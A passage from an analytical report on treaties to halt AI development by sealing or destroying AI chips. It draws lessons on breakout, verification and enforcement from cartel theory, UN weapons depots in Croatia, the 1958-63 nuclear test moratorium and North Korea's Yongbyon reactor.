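In the model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable the next time. In Green and Porter's numerical example, a price war begins about once a year and lasts ten weeks, roughly the pattern that Porter estimated for American railway freight in the 1880s. These price wars did not mean that the cartel was dying.

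Similar results exist for relations between states. Yared (2010) models bargaining between an aggressive and a non-aggressive country and finds that wars must sometimes occur, as punishment for earlier failures to bargain peacefully. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, includes imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to reduce an arms race. Inspectors of AI chips would face both, since a jump in a hall's power use might mean a forbidden run or a faulty cooling system.

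A and B could therefore write a temporary punishment into their rebuilt agreement. If the inspectors' evidence crossed an agreed line, each state could suspend certain limits for a fixed time, and then both would have to observe them again. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not settle how a party that has broken out can return, and this rule would provide a way. It would also be more forgiving than a threat to abandon the agreement forever, under which a single false alarm could end the agreement.

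In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981) found that a cartel generally does best by allowing somewhat more output than would maximise its joint profit in a single period. The firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars, which serve as the punishment, can be rarer or shorter. The more firms there are, and the more demand fluctuates, the less they can restrict output. By analogy, a rebuilt agreement with many chip-owning members and poor inspections might have to permit larger training runs than its drafters would like.

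The analogy is weakest when the punishment ends. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, so the firms face the same situation after each price war as before it. A six-month suspension of limits on AI training, by contrast, would leave A and B with two new models. With stored chips, a suspension would have to be shorter than 2.4 months to prevent A from finishing a run, and unsealing the chips would take most of that time. The states might agree to power up their halls without training anything, or use trade penalties instead.

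This kind of measured response is easier with sealed chips than with destroyed ones, because B can unseal a hall for a month and seal it again but cannot briefly rebuild a chip industry. In the cartel model, every member also suffers the punishment because nobody can identify the cheat, whereas inspectors who find broken seals in A know that A cheated. The agreement could then penalise A alone, which would be less dangerous than having both states restart.

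Gan suggests that expecting to renew an agreement repeatedly could make it easier to reach, since a side that cheats now has more to lose later, but the paper models only one round of decisions. Nobody has yet worked out what happens when parties expect to renew, break and rebuild a chip agreement while their chips and training methods improve.

### If the reversal rate changes

No evidence supports the constant rate of 0.1 a month. Research on verification has concentrated on finding violations. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others. The table gives the break-even figure for other assumptions.

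| Chance of reversal | Break-even, first agreement | Break-even, second agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a month | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 a month | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 a month | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 a month for three months, then 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| None for three months, then 0.15 a month | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 a month for half of governments, none for the rest | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The value of destroying chips depends on how much pressure outsiders can apply in the extra months it gives them. If governments respond vigorously at first and then get used to the breakout, those months are worth little. The first months of a breakout from destroyed chips may also look harmless, since A is only repairing machines, so other governments may find reasons to wait. If sanctions take time to agree on and even longer to hurt A, the extra months are worth more than the constant rate implies. Factories are also fragile,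 so sabotage could be easier while A is rebuilding than after its chips are running.

The last row may be the most realistic. Some governments break out to gain a bargaining position and will stop for an acceptable offer, while others have decided to finish regardless of the consequences. The average initial rate in that row is still 0.1 a month, but the break-even under the first agreement falls from 3.9 to 1.6. Extra time helps only against governments that can be persuaded to stop, and most of those would give up well before the sixteenth month.

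### If one round affects the next

The average of 4.9 breakouts assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses a repeated security dilemma in which each side gradually learns what kind of opponent it faces. Conflict can then spiral, persist or come and go in cycles. A and B would also learn about each other, so the outcome of the first round would help predict the second.

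Suppose each agreement faces one breakout by A. If the rounds are independent and the reversal rate is always 0.1, the chance that A completes both runs is 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62, when the parties store their chips both times, and 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.10, when they destroy them both times. If A instead has the same government throughout, with an even chance that nobody can turn that government back, the chance of two completed runs becomes 0.69 with storage and 0.51 with destruction, so destruction loses most of the protection it seemed to offer over two rounds.

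B would also learn from the first round what kind of government A has. If the chips had been destroyed and A completed its run after nearly 16 months of pressure, the chance that A is the immovable kind would rise from 50% to 96%. If A finished in 2.4 months using sealed chips, the chance would rise only to 62%, because B would have had little time to test A with pressure. B should therefore be much more pessimistic about diplomacy if the agreement collapsed after the chips were destroyed, and should look for terms that physically prevent a run, such as closed factories or the ability to disable A's chips.

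Experience could also make the second breakout easier to stop. A new government in A might regret the first breakout, and B and its allies would know which sanctions had hurt. If this doubled the reversal rate to 0.2 a month, the second-round break-even would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. That would partly restore the case for destroying the chips, which weakened when the factories reopened.

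## Stored heavy weapons in Croatia, 1992 to 1995

The chip examples rest on guesses about how fast a state could unseal its stock and whether outsiders could make it stop, but Croatia in the early 1990s is a real case. Serb forces there put tanks and artillery into depots under United Nations control, took most of them back when Croatia attacked, and stored weapons again under a second agreement, which also failed. The stored weapons still worked and stayed on their owners' territory, as sealed chips would. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky 1996), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces what happened to the depots up to the spring of 1995.

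### The Vance Plan and the two locks

When Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, Serbs made up about 12% of its population. They were the majority in a region called the Krajina, where they had already rebelled against the new Croatian leadership. With the Yugoslav army's support, Serb militias took almost a third of Croatia in less than two months. The Krajina Serbs then proclaimed their own republic, with its capital at Knin.

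In January 1992 the two sides signed a ceasefire and accepted, in principle, a plan by the UN envoy Cyrus Vance. The Yugoslav army would leave Croatia. The main Serb-held regions would become UN Protected Areas, divided into four sectors named North, South, East and West. All armed units in these areas would withdraw or disband, and local Serb units could give their weapons to the departing army or to the UN force, UNPROFOR, for safekeeping. In return, UN troops would protect the inhabitants from armed attack. The plan did not settle who would govern the areas in the long term. Croatia expected the UN to return the areas to its control, while the Serb leaders expected UN protection as they built a state there.

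Most depots had two locks, one controlled by the UN and the other by a local authority, so neither could open the door alone without breaking in. In Sector West, however, UNPROFOR had sole control of the weapons, though the owners could come in to maintain them. UNPROFOR took full responsibility for Sector East in May 1992 and for Sector West in June, but in July it was still collecting weapons in Sectors North and South. Collection in Sector West followed a written timetable and took 17 days.

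Storage at first stopped both sides from using tanks and artillery against each other, although small-arms fire continued. But many Serb fighters moved into enlarged police and militia units with automatic rifles and some machine guns, which the plan did not allow.

Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky put the number of depots at about 200. They do not count the weapons, so their figures do not show how many tanks or guns the Serbs stored, removed or returned. The UN had to spread its troops thinly. Its plan provided 10,400 infantry for all four sectors, or about 50 per depot if every one of them had stood guard, and the same troops also had to run checkpoints and patrol the front lines. They could use force only in self-defence.

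### The seizure of January 1993

By the end of 1992, the Croatian government had gained little by waiting. Refugees had not gone home, and Serb forces still blocked the main road to the Dalmatian coast at the Maslenica gorge. Svarm (1993) wrote in *The Second Serbian-Croatian War*, a report for the Belgrade weekly *Vreme*, that the Krajina authorities had warned of Croatian troops gathering near the line. Nobody took the warnings seriously, partly because people expected any offensive to come in spring.

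Croatia attacked at 7:05 a.m. on 22 January 1993. According to Svarm, the Serbs went to the depots soon afterwards. Raevsky's chapter of the UNIDIR study places the seizure after Croatian troops captured the Peruca dam on 27 January, but the first removals came earlier, because the UN Security Council had already demanded the weapons back on 25 January in *Security Council resolution 802 (1993)*. The restart therefore took three days at most. It is less clear how much the Serbs removed, because the study refers in one place to the contents of all the depots and in another to "a number of storage areas".

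The three sides gave different accounts of the fighting. Military sources in Knin told Svarm that French peacekeepers had left their posts near Zadar without warning and let Croatian saboteurs past two checkpoints, and that the saboteurs had then killed 22 Serb policemen in an ambush. Serb forces then held about 20 peacekeepers in a hotel, "for their own safety". The Security Council condemned Croatia for attacking UN troops and civilians, but also complained that the Serb authorities had failed to cooperate for months. President Franjo Tudjman of Croatia denied any aggression, saying that Croatia was using its troops on its own territory.

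Croatian forces pushed the front back by about 20 kilometres and took the Maslenica crossing and the dam. On 28 January the Krajina president, Goran Hadzic, claimed that a counter-attack had recovered 80% of the lost ground. Svarm could confirm the recapture of only two villages. Croatia kept its main gains, but Serb forces continued to shell them, and the road to the coast stayed cut.

The recovered weapons therefore reduced what Croatia gained from its attack. It is harder to judge whether they also stopped Croatia from going further. Croatia told the British government that it had only wanted to secure specific strategic locations, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament. If that was true, the Serbs may have had no larger offensive to stop. Volunteers from Serbia also helped them, so the stored weapons were not their only reinforcement.

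In Sector West, the Serbs left the depots alone. Their commanders had mobilised and were considering seizing the weapons when the UN's sector commander, General Carlos Zabala, and its civil affairs chief, Gerard Fischer, spent a night talking them out of it, promising that the UN would protect the sector. Zabala and Fischer then had to persuade the Croats, who had seen the Serbs move and were preparing for an attack, to pull back too. The two trusted officials had stopped the kind of escalation that Schelling feared between disarmed states.

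Sole UN control may also have helped, because the Serbs had no key. But they had broken into depots elsewhere despite the UN's lock, and the fighting was far from Sector West. Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky credit Zabala's determination and the trust he and Fischer had built with local leaders during the previous months.

### Fourteen months without an agreement

In Resolution 802, the UN Security Council called for Croatia to withdraw and for the Serbs to return their heavy weapons immediately. Neither did so. Hansard shows that by 9 February Tudjman was offering to leave the captured land only if the Serbs first returned their weapons to the UN and disbanded their militias. Under those terms, the Serbs would have had to disarm while facing an army that had just advanced. If Croatia had withdrawn first, it would have had to give up the crossing and the dam to an opponent that had rearmed.

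Two agreements failed to break this deadlock. In April 1993 the sides agreed that Croatia would withdraw and the Serbs would hand in their heavy weapons, supervised by 2,000 more UN troops. The reinforcements did not arrive, and the fighting went on. In July the sides signed another agreement, covering the Maslenica crossing, the dam and Zadar airport. The UN moved 2,000 troops up to the disputed areas, but Croatian commanders would not give them full access, and each side again waited for the other to comply first.

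Croatia attacked again in September 1993 and seized three Serb villages in the Medak pocket. The Serbs, whose heavy weapons were now out of storage, fired on Croatian towns along almost the whole front, and one of their rockets hit a suburb of Zagreb, the Croatian capital. After UN mediation, Croatia withdrew from the villages within about a week. UN troops who entered the villages found that the departing soldiers had destroyed most of the houses and committed atrocities against civilians. The Serbs became even more determined to keep their weapons.

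Two states that wanted to reseal their chips would face a similar problem of who goes first, though they could at least seal equal numbers on the same day. A finished AI model would be harder to deal with than captured land, because its owner could hand over one copy and keep another.

### The second agreement

A Christmas truce in 1993 led to a full ceasefire on 29 March 1994, 14 months after the seizure. Both sides had to pull their troops back at least a kilometre from the line between them, and UNPROFOR took over the strip in the middle. They also had to move mortars and anti-aircraft guns 10 kilometres back from the line, and tanks and artillery 20 kilometres. Where there was not enough room, the owners put the weapons into storage sites. UNPROFOR counted 185 sites, 136 on the Serb side and 49 on the Croatian side. By the end of May compliance was almost total.

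The sides could agree on these terms partly because the terms required less of them. Neither gave up control of its weapons, and both pulled back at the same time. UN soldiers lived at some sites, but they made only routine visits to most of them. The owners maintained the weapons, kept them ready for use and took them out for training. UNPROFOR kept a list of the weapons at each site and had to correct it as weapons moved between sites and previously undeclared ones appeared. When a commander refused to let inspectors in, they assumed that some weapons had gone, and later sightings often proved them right. Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky concluded that the sites did nothing to reduce either side's fighting ability, and that either could empty them "quickly and easily".

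Less than eight months after the signing, the Krajina Serbs moved most of their heavy weapons in Sector East out of storage and into firing positions. Some of the storage sites there had no UN guards. The cause was a battle in neighbouring Bosnia, where Krajina Serb aircraft had bombed the town of Bihac. On 21 November 1994 NATO bombed the airfield they had used, and the Krajina Serbs mobilised.

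Yet the ceasefire survived one party taking back its stored weapons, probably because the alarm had come from outside and both sides were still gaining from the calm. Croatia did not attack, and on 2 December the two sides signed an agreement on water, electricity, an oil pipeline and the motorway between Zagreb and Belgrade. The motorway opened before the end of the month, and by 11 January more than 35,000 vehicles had used it. In the chip examples, B always restarts after A does. Croatia held back, but it had less need to respond because most of its army's weapons were not in storage.

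### Sector West, May 1995

The relationship deteriorated after 12 January 1995, when Tudjman announced that UNPROFOR could not stay beyond March. By then Croatia had a much stronger army, and a new alliance between Muslims and Croats in Bosnia had left the Serbs outnumbered, with about 60,000 soldiers against 220,000, according to Raevsky. He also reports that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, had let Tudjman know as early as 1993 that he regarded the Krajina as a Croatian matter.

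A killing at a motorway fuel station led to a shooting, and the Serbs closed the road. On 1 May, Croatia then attacked Sector West with about 7,200 troops. They started at 5:30 a.m. and took the main town, Okucani, 32 hours later. The local Serbs had tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery stored under UN supervision but no time to fetch and position them. Thousands of Serbs fled. The Krajina Serbs fired rockets at Zagreb in retaliation but still lost the sector.

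In January 1993, the Serbs were able to fight back despite a restart time of up to three days, because Croatia was advancing slowly on a narrow front. The attack in Sector West was nearly over in half that time. Similarly, stored chips that their owner can unseal in two months may be enough against a rival whose run takes a year, but nearly useless against one whose run takes a few weeks.

Earlier warning might have helped, but the Serbs already had more warnings than they could act on. European monitors had accurately described the likely plan of attack more than two years before. Croatian troops moved around the sector so often that a real build-up would have looked like any earlier movement, and the Serbs could not mobilise every time. Governments watching each other's data centres for signs of a breakout would have the same difficulty if unsealing chips were expensive or provocative.

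UN troops did not resist. A Russian military newspaper reported that the Croatian command told them at 2:30 a.m. to leave their posts, and that their own headquarters ordered them off the motorway two hours later. Raevsky says other sources in the area confirmed this account. He argues that two good battalions on the motorway could have delayed the attack long enough for the Serbs to collect their weapons. That might have made Croatia reconsider, but given the balance of forces, it probably would not have saved the sector for long.

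The Croatian historian Filipović (2014) argues in *Military Operation Maslenica (1993)* that the weak foreign reaction to the 1993 attack had shown that outsiders would not stop Croatia from using force against the Krajina. This foreshadowed Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that decided the war there. In terms of the chip example, the first round showed that outside pressure was unlikely to reverse a breakout, and Croatia could plan the next one accordingly.

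### Whether storage affected the attacks

Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky describe four Croatian attacks on Serb-held areas between June 1992 and May 1995, before Operation Storm. The Serbs' heavy weapons were in different places each time.

| Attack | Serb heavy weapons nearby | Serb response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1992, near Drnis | Collection not yet complete | Bombarded the town of Sibenik | Croatia advanced several kilometres |
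| January 1993, Maslenica | In depots until the attack, then back in use | Counter-attacked and shelled captured sites | Croatia advanced about 20 kilometres |
| September 1993, Medak | Out of storage | Fired on towns along the front | Croatia took three villages, then withdrew |
| May 1995, Sector West | Mostly in depots, out of reach | Resisted briefly and fired rockets at Zagreb | Croatia took the Serb-held area in about four days |

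The Serbs' ability to rearm did not deter Croatia in January 1993. But weapons already in Serb hands did not deter it in June 1992 or September 1993 either, so storage cannot be the main reason deterrence failed. Croatia wanted its territory back and seems to have been willing to accept some shelling to get it. This fits Ford's objection that a threat to rearm will not deter a state with a strong enough reason to act.

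Storage may have affected how much Croatia gained. Croatia made its larger advances when the Serbs first had to fetch their weapons from storage. But four attacks are too few to prove the connection, and they differed in size, terrain and purpose. The Croatian army was also much stronger by 1995 than in 1992.

The Croatian case does not test the claim that stocks held by every party deter a breakout. In 1992 and 1993 the Serbs put their heavy weapons in depots, while Croatia moved its own back from the front lines and kept control of them. That resembles an agreement in which B seals its chips and A keeps running most of its own. The 1994 ceasefire looked more balanced, with 49 Croatian sites, but these held only weapons that had to stay close to the line, so the rest of Croatia's army could attack without taking any weapons out of storage.

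Tanks also differ from chips in how they help a side that starts late. A tank can fight on the day it leaves the depot, and it can directly stop an attacker's advance. Chips that B unseals after A has broken out don't slow A's run and only help B finish its own sooner.

### Agreement and enforcement

Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky concluded from Croatia and Bosnia that disarming the sides in an unfinished war requires an agreement that serves each side's interests and an outside force that can credibly enforce it. They also argued that whoever takes a party's weapons must take responsibility for defending it.

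The best evidence for enforcement in this case comes from Sector West in September 1993. UNPROFOR's Argentine battalion made the Croats dismantle their unauthorised police posts, then gave the Serbs a week to leave the front line. When the Serbs stayed, the Argentines cut the Serbs' telephone lines during the night, blocked the roads from their barracks and surrounded each post of two to five men with 18 soldiers and armoured vehicles. They gave every Serb a receipt for his weapon and sent him home. The Serb commanders threatened to take the weapons back by force but never did. However, the battalion had seized mostly rifles, and it left alone a suspected Bosnian Serb brigade elsewhere in the sector.

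The 1994 ceasefire fits the theory less well. UNPROFOR could not have kept either side out of most of the storage sites, yet both respected the agreement for months, apparently mainly because they shared an interest in doing so. The theory is also hard to disprove, because the study often infers the parties' interests from what they did. For example, Raevsky says the Serbs accepted the Argentine operation because it was to their advantage or not worth fighting over. If they had fought, he could have explained that by a lack of shared interest.

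"Enforcement" also covers both keeping the owner out of the depot and protecting the owner from attack while the weapons are inside. In January 1993 UNPROFOR could do neither in most of the Krajina, but the Serbs could at least take back their weapons to defend themselves. In May 1995 the Serbs in Sector West had neither their weapons nor UN protection, and stronger locks would have made their position worse. A chip agreement that made seals very hard to break would leave a law-abiding state similarly exposed unless someone else could stop the state that cheated.

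## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the treaty that replaced it

In late 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons, and both kept some ability to start again, whereas in Croatia mainly one side had put its heavy weapons into depots. The Soviet Union resumed testing after 34 months, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 they signed a treaty against tests in the air, and neither has conducted one since. Nobody sealed the test sites, so the case is better evidence about readiness to restart than about storage.

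### A pause without inspectors

The Soviet government announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put great political pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union agreed to the talks but not to the suspension. It tested again that autumn and stopped on 3 November, after which both countries refrained from testing. These dates come from *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history by a scientist who had helped to run the American tests, completed by his colleagues after his death.

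The two governments had signed nothing, and no inspector visited either side's test sites. In Geneva the Western powers wanted 20 inspections a year and then came down to 12, while the Soviet Union offered three and insisted on a veto. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the Soviet resistance partly to a fear that inspectors would discover how far Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

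France did not join the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, the Soviet negotiator warned that further French tests might compel his country to resume its own. When Moscow announced new tests that August, it complained that France had been testing on behalf of the Western bloc while the Soviet Union held back. The French tests were probably more a pretext than a cause, because 18 months had passed since the first one. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the crisis over Berlin had strengthened their case.

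### Two weeks underground, eight months in the air

On 28 August 1961 the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. Two days later it announced that it would resume nuclear testing.

| Date | Event | Days since the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1961 | First Soviet test | 0 |
| 5 September | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September | First American underground test | 14 |
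| 2 November | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
| Early November | Soviet series ends after about 45 explosions | About 65 |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy authorises atmospheric tests | 182 |
| 25 April 1962 | First American atmospheric test | 236 |

On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no new inspections. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the next two days. Kennedy then ordered American underground tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), but left the offer open until 9 September.

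A month earlier, a panel of scientists had told President Kennedy that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. The quick response to the Soviet tests was mostly a political signal. General Austin Betts, who ran the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, told the laboratories that testing on schedule mattered more than collecting data. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked how soon the commission could set off an explosion big enough for foreign observers to feel.

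American atmospheric testing took far longer to restart. The Soviet Union finished its whole series more than five months before the first new American test above the Pacific. This gap corresponds to the lead in the chip examples, although neither country was racing towards a single finished product. In March 1962, Kennedy judged that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority, but that another series might if the West did not respond.

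The American series used more than 100 aircraft, 40 warships and 28,000 service members, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Department funding was $50 million for the first budget year and was expected to be $100 million for the second, according to an official paper in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation that has collected documents on Pacific testing. Kennedy had planned on two or three months of tests, but they lasted until November, partly because rockets carrying some of the bombs failed. One rocket exploded 59 seconds after launch, and a high-altitude shot called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt.

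In March 1962, the New Zealand Press Association's *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests* reported Khrushchev's warning that American atmospheric tests would "undoubtedly" bring a new Soviet series. The Soviet Union began that series in August, so each side had now restarted testing in response to the other.

### What each side had kept ready

Luck played a large part in the speed of the first American reply. Most of the people who knew how to run a test had stayed at the two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. At the Nevada test site, contractors were still working on nuclear rockets, peaceful uses of explosions and research into detecting underground tests. By August 1961 the site had about 20,000 feet of tunnels and four drilled holes. Los Alamos alone had kept five devices ready since May. Betts thought the site could handle perhaps four tests with useful measurements before it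 ran short of cable and prepared holes.

The United States had largely dismantled its Pacific test site, and on 30 June 1961, nine weeks before the Soviet restart, it closed down the military task force that ran overseas tests. According to undated advice in the ICAAD archive, limited preparations could have kept Eniwetok, one of the old Pacific sites, within three months of a test. If that was right, fairly modest spending might have saved several months.

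Officials held back from preparing partly because they feared discovery. In May 1961 Betts warned that disclosure might make the United States appear to be negotiating in bad faith. The commission approved some quiet work and charged it to the budget for detection research. In July reporters toured the Nevada site and published stories about tunnels meant for nuclear tests. Livermore's director, John Foster, argued that the work was no longer secret and could speed up, but Betts replied that his orders were still to do nothing the press could notice. At the end of August nobody had bought the cable, and nobody had permission to drill new holes.

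Much less is known about the Soviet preparations. American officials inferred them from the pace of the tests, since a country could hardly have improvised 45 explosions in 65 days. In his foreword to Ogle's book, Foster concluded that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret while the United States was "severely self-constrained". He was not neutral, having pressed for testing throughout the moratorium, but the dates support his conclusion.

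The Soviet Union broke the moratorium even though the United States was ready to respond. Khrushchev had said in 1960 that a country that broke the moratorium would force others to do the same. He may have thought the response would be slow, or he may have wanted the tests enough to accept a fast one. A government considering whether to unseal its chips could reason either way, and a rival would find it hard to tell which.

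### Kennedy's conclusion and the four safeguards

Kennedy announced the atmospheric tests in a broadcast address, issued as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said his government had learned enough about secret preparations "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected repeating the pause while keeping American tests constantly ready, which his administration had studied and found "impossible of execution". In a free society, he argued, the government could not keep its best scientists concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word.

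Eighteen months later Kennedy promised the Senate something close to it. He had pushed harder for a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and talks in Moscow the following July began by seeking a ban on all tests. The three governments again could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions, so they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Unlike the moratorium, the treaty was binding and had no end date, but it covered fewer kinds of test and also had no inspectors. The official history of ACDA, the American arms control agency of the time, noted that the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections a year once it had signed.

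The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and make the country less vigilant. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists the four safeguards they required in return for their support: a vigorous programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on these points in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 10 September. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

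### Twelve years of standing readiness

The United States funded equipment and crews to keep its promise of prompt atmospheric testing, known as Safeguard C. The Air Force modified several large jets to carry measuring instruments and kept B-52 bombers to drop the test devices and other aircraft to sample the clouds. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico practised with scientists who had taken part in the 1962 tests. Johnston Island in the Pacific served as a base, and a site in Hawaii launched sampling rockets.

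The State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* lists $88.0 million for this safeguard in fiscal 1964 and a proposed $77.4 million for fiscal 1965. Those sums cover only the Defense Department's share, but they exceeded what the department was spending on the first two safeguards combined.

A planning directive in the ICAAD archive shows how the intended response time grew.

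| Period | Planned delay from order to test | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 plan | 2 months for the first tests, up to 24 for the last | Crews, aircraft and island base maintained |
| After October 1969 | 5–6 months for early tests, 12–14 for some high-altitude ones | Joint exercises ended, contractor support cut by about half |
| From January 1976 | None specified | "Basic capability" only |
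| From late 1993 | None | Congress bans spending on it |

Under the 1968 plan, the United States could have been ready to test before another party's three months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty ran out. It lost this readiness when budget pressure led to the cuts of October 1969. Ogle's editors say that the programme had effectively ended by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support. President Ford then removed the word "promptly" from Safeguard C, which lowered the standard enough for the programme to meet it. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs still judged support for the safeguard adequate, according to a chronology released by the Department of Defense.

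Kennedy's 1962 objection was therefore partly wrong. The United States kept a standby force for some years but lost interest as the emergency receded. A state with sealed chips might likewise dismiss its crews and use the chips' power supply for something else, and inspectors who only counted chips would not notice.

### Whether readiness held the treaty together

The treaty lasted, unlike the moratorium. One difference was that the United States stayed ready to resume testing under the treaty, so it could answer a breakout in two months instead of eight. That readiness may not be why the Soviet Union kept the treaty.

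Later history counts against the idea that American readiness kept the Soviet Union from resuming atmospheric tests. That readiness weakened in 1969 and was nearly gone by 1975, but the Soviet Union still did not resume them. Readiness may have mattered in the first six years, when the crews were still training and memories of 1961 were fresh. American records cannot settle whether it did, because they do not show how Soviet leaders weighed it.

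There is better evidence that readiness helped bring the treaty into existence. It won over the Joint Chiefs and helped persuade Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, and other senators followed him. The treaty needed two-thirds of the votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. In a copy of the debate filed as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator took comfort from Kennedy's promise to stay ready in case the treaty failed. The safeguard also made it acceptable to prepare openly. Before 1961 American officials had hidden their preparations for fear of seeming insincere, but after 1963 Congress expected to hear about them. A chip agreement that openly allowed each party a defined level of readiness could remove the same suspicion of insincerity.

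The legality of underground tests is the strongest of the other explanations for the treaty's survival. The moratorium had covered every kind of test, so a government that wanted to test had to break it. After 1963 a government could test underground without breaking the treaty. Underground testing also proved more useful than experts had expected. In September 1961 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, doubted that tests much above 100 kilotons would be practical underground. Later tests proved him wrong, and by 1971 a Pentagon official was crediting underground testing with much of the effectiveness of America's newest missiles. The Congressional Research Service cites this progress as one reason Ford could weaken Safeguard C. Underground testing also kept the laboratories in practice, though Foster thought it preserved only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require.

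Public fear of fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the air, also mattered, but it was not enough by itself. Both governments tested in the air in 1961 and 1962 despite it, and Kennedy assured the public at length that the dose would be tiny. The fear had more influence once they could test underground instead, which spread far less dust. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither superpower resumed such tests in response, although Moscow had emphasized the French tests in 1961. Other states' tests seem to have been a reason to restart only for a government that already wanted to.

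Tests in the atmosphere were easier to detect than tests underground, but the American system still had gaps. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* (1961), Fisk told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the system could detect essentially nothing above 30 to 50 kilometres and might miss an atmospheric explosion of a few hundred kilotons in a remote area. The United States was already improving the system, and a cheat could not have counted on these gaps for long. The Soviet tests of 1961 surprised Washington because it had missed the months of preparation beforehand, although American instruments detected the tests themselves without difficulty.

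The treaty probably lasted mainly because its parties could replace the tests they gave up with underground ones. That makes it an awkward model for a halt to AI development. Parties to a chip agreement might likewise be more content if they could keep training models below some limit. But underground tests went on improving nuclear weapons for decades, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop AI from improving.

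### Talk of new tests since October 2025

The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Four years later it signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the larger powers' restraint again depends mostly on voluntary moratoriums.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries' programmes. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said three days later that the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Putin nevertheless told his ministries to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests, and his defence minister recommended starting work at once at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. Putin repeated that Russia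 would not test unless another nuclear power did. China denied testing in secret and urged Washington to keep to its moratorium.

In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a small, concealed nuclear test in June 2020. China also denied this, and the international body that monitors for nuclear explosions said its network had detected nothing at the time that looked like a nuclear test. Such an accusation is hard to disprove without inspections, and a country can use it to justify a restart whether or not it is true.

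A second American restart would probably be slower than the first. Government plans from the 2010s allowed two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented underground test, although a simple one could be ready in six to ten months. In 1961 the engineers in Nevada had gone less than three years without testing.

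## North Korea's reactor, frozen and restarted

In 1994 and again in 2007, international inspectors sealed a reactor and the plants that served it at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, whereas neither superpower sealed its test sites under the 1958 moratorium. North Korea ended both arrangements and resumed making plutonium. Under the second arrangement, it had also disabled some of the machinery and blown up a cooling tower, so the site can be used to compare sealing, disabling and destroying parts of the same programme.

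The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the inspections, and most of the dates come from its reports. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who visited Yongbyon several times, is the best outside witness to what happened between inspections.

### From uranium to plutonium

A fuel plant at Yongbyon makes uranium metal rods for the reactor, which holds around 8,000 of them and can generate about 5 megawatts of electricity. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium becomes plutonium. Operators later unload the rods, now called spent fuel, and workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve them to extract the plutonium. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) estimates that the reactor produces about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

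Of everything at Yongbyon, the spent rods most resemble sealed chips, because the owner already has them and needs only one more step to use them. The reactor and the fuel plant are more like chip factories, because they determine how soon the owner can get more.

### Eight years under seal

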